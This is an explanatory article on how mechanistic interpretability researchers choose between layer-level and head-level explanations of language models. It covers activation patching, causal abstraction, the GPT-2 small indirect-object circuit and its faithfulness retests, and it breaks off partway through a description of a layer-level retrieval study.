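# Layer-level and head-level explanation in mechanistic interpretability: how researchers choose what to explain and how finely

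## What it means to explain a language model by layers or by attention heads

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Today it usually studies language models, which are networks that take in text and output a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers can read and change every weight and every intermediate number in such a network. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction*, they already know all the low-level causal facts. But they still lack a description short enough for a person to follow. Any such description leaves out some details and groups others together, so researchers have to decide how large its parts should be.

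The granularity of an explanation is the size of the smallest part of the model it refers to. Researchers can explain a model in terms of whole layers, single attention heads inside those layers, or smaller parts such as neurons (a neuron is one number in one of the network's internal vectors) and features (a feature is a direction in the space of those vectors that represents one recognisable property of the text).

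### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. The layers then update each position's vector, called the residual stream, in sequence. Each layer has an attention sublayer, made of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small, write the attention step as a sum. If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, the stream becomes $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$. The MLP, written $m_i$ here, then reads this updated stream and adds an output of its own. Over a whole layer, leaving out some rescaling steps:

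$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i\Big(x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)\Big)$$

The MLP processes each token position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, and gives each a weight. It then transforms a copy of the stream at each of those positions, multiplies each copy by its weight, and adds them all to the stream at the current position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token.

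Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the starting vector plus all the contributions made so far. An experimenter can therefore replace one term of that sum while leaving the others unchanged.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching is the standard experiment for finding out which parts of a model matter. It replaces an internal activation with its value on another input and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", whose correct continuations are "Rome" and "Paris". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved activation from the same place in the model. The experimenter then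 compares the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", with its value in an ordinary run of the Colosseum prompt.

Suppose the pasted activation is the whole residual stream at one layer and one position, and, for simplicity, that each landmark is a single token. Some results then follow from the architecture alone. Patching the stream at "The" never has an effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Patching it at the landmark before the first layer is equivalent to replacing the word in the prompt, so the answer becomes "Paris". After the last layer, the same patch has no effect, because no later part of the model reads that position. Patching at the final token, "in", has no effect before the first layer and switches the answer completely to "Paris" after the last. The experimenter learns in which layers the effect moves from the landmark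 to the final token, and hence in which layers the heads carry the landmark's information across.

A stream patch carries everything the model has computed so far at that position. If pasting the stream after layer 20 at "in" changes the answer, then the information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum is present there by layer 20. The experiment does not show which layer or head put it there, or what form it takes (the landmark's name, the city, or perhaps only the country).

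A head patch is narrower, replacing only the output of one head at "in". This adds $h_{i,j}(\text{Louvre}) - h_{i,j}(\text{Colosseum})$ to the stream and leaves the earlier layers and neighbouring heads unchanged. Later layers then recompute on the altered stream. A large shift towards "Paris" means that this head's contribution carries landmark-specific information and that later parts of the model use it. However, an earlier MLP may have computed that information, and the head may only have moved it. The experiment also doesn't show the route from the head to the output. To trace that route, researchers use path patching, a variant in which the pasted value reaches only one chosen recipient.

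A patch that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. Pasting single activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words restores "Prize" only when the activation is the neuron's. The head's output fails because the word "Peace" is still missing. Pasting activations from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are all needed. The first procedure, called denoising, tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the second, called noising, tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can identify very different sets of parts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts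 such techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The Nobel case is a counterexample, because the head's output holds half of what the model needs, yet patching it alone leaves the output unchanged.

Noising can understate a head's importance in models with backup heads, which take over when the main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, but ranking heads by effect will place the main head too low. This is mainly a problem for explanations by heads, because a patch to the residual stream replaces the contributions of the main and backup heads together once both have written to it.

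These findings apply only to the chosen prompts. Replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal parts of the model that distinguish the two people. Parts that only encode that the answer should be a country will show no effect, because both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the measure or the altered prompt can also change which parts seem important, based on experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

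Ablation is a cruder method than patching. The experimenter removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input, rather than pasting in a value from a matched prompt. Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value, because later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead. Ablation finds parts that matter for any reason, even one unrelated to the question being studied. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the units that interpretability researchers work with, gives an example from grammatical agreement. Knocking out a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the score of the right verb after "dog", but this would teach a researcher next to nothing about grammar.

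### What smaller parts cost

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120. The counts below are calculated for 100 prompt pairs, with one patched run for each part of the model on each pair, at a single token position.

| Parts tested | GPT-2 small | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer | 1,200 runs | 8,000 runs |
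| Each head | 14,400 runs | 512,000 runs |
| Each pair of heads | about 1.03 million runs | about 1.31 billion runs |

Testing at each of fifteen token positions multiplies every entry by fifteen, and each run of the larger model uses more than 500 times as many parameters. If several heads do a job jointly, or can substitute for one another, researchers have to test sets of heads that may be larger than pairs, and $N$ parts have $2^N$ subsets. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test one by one, while its 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

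Researchers can reduce the number of runs by using gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. If $m$ is the measured output and $h$ an activation, the slope $\partial m / \partial h$ multiplied by the difference between the pasted value and the original estimates the patch's effect on $m$. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all parts at once, so the number of runs per prompt pair no longer grows with the number of parts. However, the estimate assumes that the network responds linearly around its current state, and it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for speeding up work on large models. Their rule of thumb for any model is to start with a coarse unit, the residual stream, and examine finer parts only afterwards.

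Explaining a head takes researchers' time as well as machine time. One experiment can show that a head matters, but finding out what it does takes several more, in which researchers look at which tokens it attends to and run tests designed for that head.

### The quantities that researchers trade

Wang and colleagues complained in 2022 that most earlier work in the field either dealt with simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger models "with broad strokes". They gave a head-by-head account of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. This is still a modest behaviour in a small model, though it occurs in ordinary English.

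The complaint is about how difficult the behaviour is and how fine-grained the explanation is. Researchers have no agreed scale for difficulty. Addition with a fixed modulus is easy in the sense that anyone can write the rule on one line and check every case, while nobody can write down the whole procedure for a hard behaviour such as answering a question about a page of prose.

Faithfulness is how closely a model reproduces its usual behaviour when only the parts included in the explanation work normally. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the explanation and compare the logit difference with that of the intact model. The score means little unless the explanation's granularity is also reported, because a high score is easier to get when the explanation includes more of the network. An explanation that consists of whole layers keeps thousands of unexamined computations running,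 and one that included the entire network would score perfectly without explaining anything.

Scope is the range of inputs, tasks and models for which the explanation is claimed to hold. Labour is the machine time plus the hours people spend working out what each part does. Researchers usually have to adjust the other quantities because labour is limited. A researcher who goes from layers to heads in Llama 2 70B has 64 times as many parts to account for, and with a fixed budget will have to choose a smaller model, a narrower set of prompts or an easier behaviour, or leave more of the behaviour unexplained.

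### When a coarse account is a true simplification

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a detailed one. It gives a reason to think that a layer-level account can be less detailed than a head-level one without being less true.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, hypothesized to add the first two and then add the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), both the network and the hypothesis give 6, but this is weak evidence because many procedures give 6. The experimenter therefore replaces the intermediate sum in the hypothesis with the one from the input (4, 5, 6), so the answer should now be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter finds the place that supposedly holds the intermediate sum and pastes in its activation from the run on (4, 5,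 6). If the network also outputs 12, and the match persists for every pair of inputs and for the place that supposedly holds the third number, then the two-step procedure is a true simplification of the network. The pasting is the same operation as activation patching, but the theory adds a prediction of the exact result.

In general, let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the simple one. Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on $L$ into one on $H$. The condition is that, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

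$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" means letting the altered model settle into its resulting state. One can change the network, run it and then simplify, or simplify first and then make the change. Both routes must end in the same place. The guarantee, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) puts it, is that each mechanism in the simple model is "a faithful rendering" of the mechanisms underneath.

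Geiger and colleagues show that every simplification of this kind breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three hidden units compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ (each set to zero if negative) and $x_1 + x_2$, and its output is half their total. The simplification ignores the third unit by feeding the inputs directly into the output, merges the other two units into one variable, and then merges that variable's infinitely many values into two, according to whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The resulting rule outputs $x_1$ if it is and $x_2$ otherwise, which is less detailed than the network but still describes it exactly. Going from heads to layers also merges several variables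 into one.

Merging can also break the condition. Suppose a variable is 0 or 1 and a second variable equals the first plus 2. If an account treats 0 and 1 as one value, it no longer determines whether the second variable is 2 or 3. A layer-level account fails in the same way if it merges two states of a layer that lead to different answers.

An explanation can also mislead by being too fine-grained. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson falsely implies that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one. Attributing a model's behaviour to one attention head can mislead in the same way, if turning that head off would have led another to take over its function and left the behaviour unchanged.

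For toy problems, researchers can check the condition completely. Geiger and colleagues do so for a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes, which has 81 possible inputs and 531,441 interventions of the largest type. Nobody can do that for a language model, so work on large models in practice aims at approximate causal abstraction, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions after which the network and the simple account give the same output. Researchers have to choose how high a score is high enough and which set of interventions to sample from. If the pasted activations come from the same input as the activations they replace, the score only measures whether the network and the simple account agree on ordinary inputs.

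### How Mueller and colleagues compare units of analysis

Causal abstraction tests a proposed explanation but does not determine which parts of the model to build it from. Mueller and colleagues, who address that question across the whole literature, consider a good unit to be one that strikes the best available balance among four criteria. Sparsity means that the explanation uses as little of the network as possible. Generality means that it covers the widest range of data, and selectivity means that it covers the behaviour in question and as little else as possible. Faithfulness means fidelity to the original model. They add human understandability when the purpose is to explain behaviour to people. Researchers often measure faithfulness and increasingly measure sparsity, but they seldom measure generality and hardly ever measure selectivity. Nobody yet has a reliable measure of understandability.

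| Unit | Separate tests needed | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, or its attention or MLP sublayer | One per layer | Few to search; broad in what it covers | Neither sparse nor selective; hard to interpret |
| Attention head | One per head | Easy to list; tracks relations between tokens | Almost always serves several functions; other heads may compensate |
| Neuron | One per neuron | Fine-grained; native to the model | Often responds to unrelated things; very many of them |
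| Direction (feature) | No finite list without extra training | Easiest to interpret; selective | The training may find things that the model does not use |

Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey that all information must pass through a layer's full output, so replacing that output at every position has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Informative experiments at this level patch one position at a time, or patch only the attention or MLP output. Even then, they judge layers too coarse to explain behaviour or to verify a hypothesis about mechanism, and recommend them for narrowing a search or finding where to edit a model. To explain behaviour without a prior hypothesis, they would start from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network. If computing power is plentiful, they don't recommend starting from heads in any of the research scenarios they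 work through.

Not all researchers choose units as the survey recommends. The explanation of name completion in GPT-2 small uses heads. An explanation of how models retrieve an answer from a text uses layers and covers eighteen models, which would take a great deal of work to analyse head by head. Mueller and colleagues present their recommendations as hypotheses. They observe that most studies compare a new method only with others that use the same unit, so there is little direct evidence on which size of unit explains more of the same behaviour in the same model.

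## Name completion in GPT-2 small, explained head by head

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research set out to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from the input tokens to the output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the team called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

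### Why the team chose this task

The task has a simple rule, which is to output whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. Researchers can generate thousands of prompts from templates, which lets them change one thing at a time. GPT-2 small learned the behaviour from ordinary text, along with everything else it does, whereas a toy network learns only one task. The team wanted to know whether anyone could explain a real language model in this way.

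They also chose it because they expected to succeed. A task with discrete steps seemed more likely to be carried out by discrete parts of the network, and a single circuit (the subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour) seemed more likely to account for all of it. The team called this "streetlight interpretability", which recalls the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general, and suspected that most behaviours of language models consist of many heuristics spread thinly over many parts. Their result is therefore evidence that a head-by-head account is possible for at least one natural behaviour, but it doesn't show how often researchers would succeed with behaviours they chose for their importance.

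The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 English first names and with places and objects from short lists, all single tokens. Each template comes in two orders. The Mary and John sentence puts the indirect object first, which researchers call ABBA. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA. Over 100,000 prompts, the model's score, or logit, for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

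### Seven classes of heads

A model can solve the task by finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out this procedure, each at particular token positions. These head-position pairs make up 1.1% of the total. (Some abstracts give 28 heads, but the paper's own list has 26.) In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

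| Class | Heads | Active at | Mostly attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | The same signal by another route |
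| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Replaces the name movers when they are off |

Processing starts at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, so from the second "John" they attend to "went". Normally they would then raise the score of "went" as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use their output to locate the first "John", a use the team had not expected.

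The next steps happen at "to", the last token, where the model must produce the answer. A head sets its attention weights by matching a query, computed at the current position, against a key at each position. The information it then copies is called the value. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) copy the information about the repeat from the second "John" to "to". This information changes the name movers' queries at "to" so that they match "Mary" better than either "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" into the residual stream at "to", which raises the score of "Mary" as the answer.

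### How path patching finds the heads

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards. They introduced path patching to trace the route by which a head affects the answer, which ordinary activation patching doesn't show.

To test whether head 8.6 affects the answer by changing the query of name mover 9.9, the experimenter first runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and saves the activations from both runs. The next two runs use the original prompt. The third run replaces 8.6's output with the one from the three-name run, holds every other head at its saved original output, and records the query that 9.9 would compute. The fourth run replaces only 9.9's query, using the recorded one, and recomputes everything after it. The change in logit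 difference measures how much the path from 8.6 to 9.9's query matters. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Because the MLPs recompute freely in the third run, a path that counts as direct may still pass through several MLPs.

With the final scores as the recipient, three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) produced a large drop and two (10.7 and 11.10) produced a large rise. The first three, called name movers, put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score, with a correlation above 0.81. The team also tested whether the heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the head's own weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. A head's copy score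 is the share of names that pass this test. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the other two heads, called negative name movers, scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed the four S-inhibition heads. To find out what these heads pass on, the team pasted in their outputs from altered prompts. Some alterations changed which name was the repeated one, and others changed where its first occurrence stood. Let $P$ be 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is right, random or reversed. The resulting logit difference was close to

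$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal value. Reversing the position alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". The name movers thus avoid a place in the sentence more than they avoid a particular name. The place seems to be relative, since a longer opening that left the distance between the two "Johns" unchanged made no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

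Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then identified the duplicate-token and induction heads one step further back. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while outputs from prompts with a different name in the same place caused less than 8%.

Most of these heads behave similarly outside the task. On random tokens repeated in the same order, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. Head 0.10 failed the corresponding test for duplicate-token heads. On ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name. The team skipped some checks of the weights of the duplicate-token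 and induction heads for lack of time.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found every head of this type, the team removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and kept eight heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the last two favour "John".

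*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the repair to two mechanisms. Head 10.7, a negative head, lowers the score of a word that appears earlier in the text when earlier layers already predict that word strongly. With the name movers off, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. The name movers' output also normally reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary", so without that output the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this backup effect in head 10.6, whose direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed.

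This makes it hard to compile a complete list of heads. A researcher who tests heads one at a time in the intact model will rank head 10.6 near the bottom and leave it out. Researchers can find it by removing the name movers first, but they have to know which heads to remove, and removing the backups as well may cause other heads to compensate. Attention patterns can help because head 10.6 places 29% of its attention on the indirect object even in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses such patterns to identify the known backups with an accuracy score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. This works for name movers because researchers already know what those heads attend to.

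Backups also occur outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text and found that later parts often compensated. The repair was partial, varied considerably from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot. Some of it came from the model's final rescaling step and some from small sets of neurons, so a list of attention heads can't include every backup. Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches parts off at random, but Rushing and Nanda still consider the cause unknown.

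### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally, at their own positions, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the whole model $M$. The team replaced all other head outputs with their averages over the three-name prompts, while the MLPs ran as usual. These averages preserve what a template's sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it expects a name.

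The results depended heavily on the choice of averages. In an early version, the team averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have almost no effect. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so the averages preserved that information.

Faithfulness is measured by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of $F(M) = 3.56$, so the team says the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

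Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful and still omit half the explanation. The omission shows up when an experimenter removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the model still works and the circuit doesn't. So for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

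$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The gap was small for the random subsets that the team tried, and for whole classes of heads. The circuit failed when they used a greedy search, which adds heads to $K$ one by one so as to make the gap large. The worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One of the sets from the search consisted of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which belong to three different classes, and the team couldn't say what such mixtures revealed about the missing parts.

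A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head $v$, there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ along with $K$ changes the result compared with removing $K$ alone. All 26 heads passed this test, but the change only had to reach 1% of the original logit difference. Backup head 9.0 passed because removing it after all the name movers and negative heads lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

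For comparison, the team scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Omitting both heads that raise the right answer and heads that lower it can produce errors that cancel. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Completeness was the only criterion that gave a reason to prefer the full 26-head circuit, and few researchers have used it since. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, attribute this to the criterion's complexity and the amount of computation it requires.

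### What the account leaves out

The circuit consists only of attention heads, and every experiment supporting it left the MLPs unchanged. When the team removed MLPs one at a time, only the first made much difference. When they removed all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model preferred the wrong name. Together, the later MLPs are therefore essential, but the team didn't explain what they do. The team also didn't derive the heads' behaviour from the model's parameters, apart from partial checks such as the copy score.

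The third gap is that the team had no good explanation for why the logit difference varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%. They suspected that different templates use slightly different circuits and that meaning plays a part. For example, Elizabeth might well give a bone to a dog, but if she gives a kiss, a person's name is more likely. Because they averaged every experiment over all the templates, they may have found only the circuit that was most active overall.

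### Predicting the model's mistakes

An explanation should help predict where the model will fail. If GPT-2 small identifies the subject by its repetition, then repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that mention the recipient a second time, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The team came up with the prediction in about an hour, and concedes that anyone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

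*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit makes this mistake much less often than the full model on prompts with both names doubled. In the isolated circuit, S-inhibition head 8.6 receives information only from the second mention of the subject, so it always suppresses the right word. In the intact model, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", as Wang and colleagues had noticed. The weakness follows from the idea behind the circuit, that the model relies on repetition, but the circuit as they specified it lacks the connections that produce the weakness.

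The same happens on ordinary prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choice with the model's on each prompt. With averages as replacement values, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right and on 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other 84.8% of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Its faithfulness in the same test was still 96%, because errors are too rare to affect an average much. The circuit also agreed with the model less often on errors than on correct answers that were equally close, so the disagreement is not only due to close calls, where any disturbance could flip the answer.

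They then searched for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions and a constant bias towards the subject's name both did worse. In one case where the model wrongly chose "Courtney" over "Sara", the restored heads had carried information from the context that changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. The 26 heads explain GPT-2 small's successes much better than its failures, which matters for using circuits to diagnose faults.

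Some of the failures are concentrated on particular names, which an average over random names would hide. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on all of the roughly 9 million BABA prompts that the original templates, names, places and objects allow. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of them, about 125,000 prompts, many with Lisa as the subject. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was only 0.02, compared with 1.82 for Lisa with other recipients. GPT-2 medium failed on just 0.044% of the same prompts and GPT-2 large on 0.064%, with no obvious pattern in the names for either model.

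### How the score depends on the test

In another retest, a member of the team applied causal scrubbing, a procedure Redwood Research had developed for testing explanations. A researcher using it first states which information each part of the model uses. The researcher then replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant to a part with its value on another input, separately along each route through the network. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should persist.

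The first version let all the MLPs operate along the circuit's routes and retained 50% of the logit difference. The second kept only the direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus the first MLP's input to the name movers, and retained 22%. In both versions, results varied so much between prompts that the standard deviation exceeded the mean. The original 87% came from a more lenient test, which specified the heads but let information pass between them by any route.

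Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of the original test one at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with values from a single three-name prompt instead of averages | Lower |
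| Ignore which token positions each head belongs to | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Ablating connections at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Causal scrubbing also tests the connections, and it gave 50% or less. The two methods use different replacement values and treat the routes differently, so neither figure can be taken as the circuit's faithfulness.

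Miller and colleagues also scored the circuit on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues think a good circuit's scores should have a low spread as well as a high average.

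They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero destroys everything a head contributes, so the circuit has to include whatever tells the model that a name comes next. Replacing activations with their averages keeps that information, so the circuit doesn't need to supply it. Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer whose program they know exactly. One of its connections carries only token positions. That connection belongs in the correct circuit when activations are set to zero, but not when they are replaced with values from another input of the same length, because the positions are identical. A score of 87% therefore means little without a description of what replaced the activations outside the circuit.

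### Other models and other sentences

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the IOI circuit exists beyond one finished model. They examined models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Individual heads changed roles during training. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. The procedure stayed the same even as the heads changed. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition continued to account for most of the computation at each step of the procedure, by measures that were generally above 50%.

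The models differed in some details. The smallest used no duplicate-token heads. In Pythia, the type of head that lowers the score of "Mary" in GPT-2 small helped instead, by suppressing "John", the name that occurs more often. A list of heads is therefore valid for one model at one point in training, while the description by classes applies more widely. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

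Even within GPT-2 small, the 26 heads don't do the same thing on every prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that the model got right. For each head, the method looks for the smallest contributions from earlier parts of the model whose removal would stop the head attending where it does. The circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA. The groups shared many contributions, but name mover 9.9 received markedly different ones in each. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. In an ABBA prompt the right name is the first of the pair, so the mark doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel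 structure.

This confirms Wang and colleagues' suspicion that their averages covered more than one mechanism. The descriptions are less certain than the split itself, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a statistical check. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped instead by the wording of the template, and the order of the names made little difference.

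In larger models, the circuits found by automated search also depend on the sentences used in the search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on ABBA prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, scored 0.96 on ABBA prompts, 0.86 on BABA prompts, and 0.67 on sentences with three people.

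## Retrieval from a text in eighteen models, explained layer by layer

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the head-by-head study of name completion in GPT-2 small, used a much coarser unit in his next project. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) explain, in terms of layers alone, how language models find a piece of information in a text, such as the name of the city in a short story. They tested the explanation on 18 open models, from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) to Llama 2 70B (70 billion). They did the work in 2023, so it covers no newer models.

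They say they chose layers because these were fine enough for the high-level causal account they wanted and kept the experiments practical to run across many models and tasks. Layers also make models easier to compare. Researchers can ask what happens halfway through the layers of any transformer, but a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. In a post about the project, Alexandre Variengien writes that he wanted to know whether language models have anything like organs, meaning large structures that do the same job in different models and on different kinds of text.

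### Tasks with interchangeable questions

Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in six domains. Every prompt has a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about the story. The model's next token should be the answer.

| Domain | Tasks | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 3 | The city of a story, or the main character's name or job |
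| Translation | 3 | The surname that comes next in a partly translated article |
| Factual recall | 2 | A fact about a person or country, such as the continent where Muhammad Ali lived |
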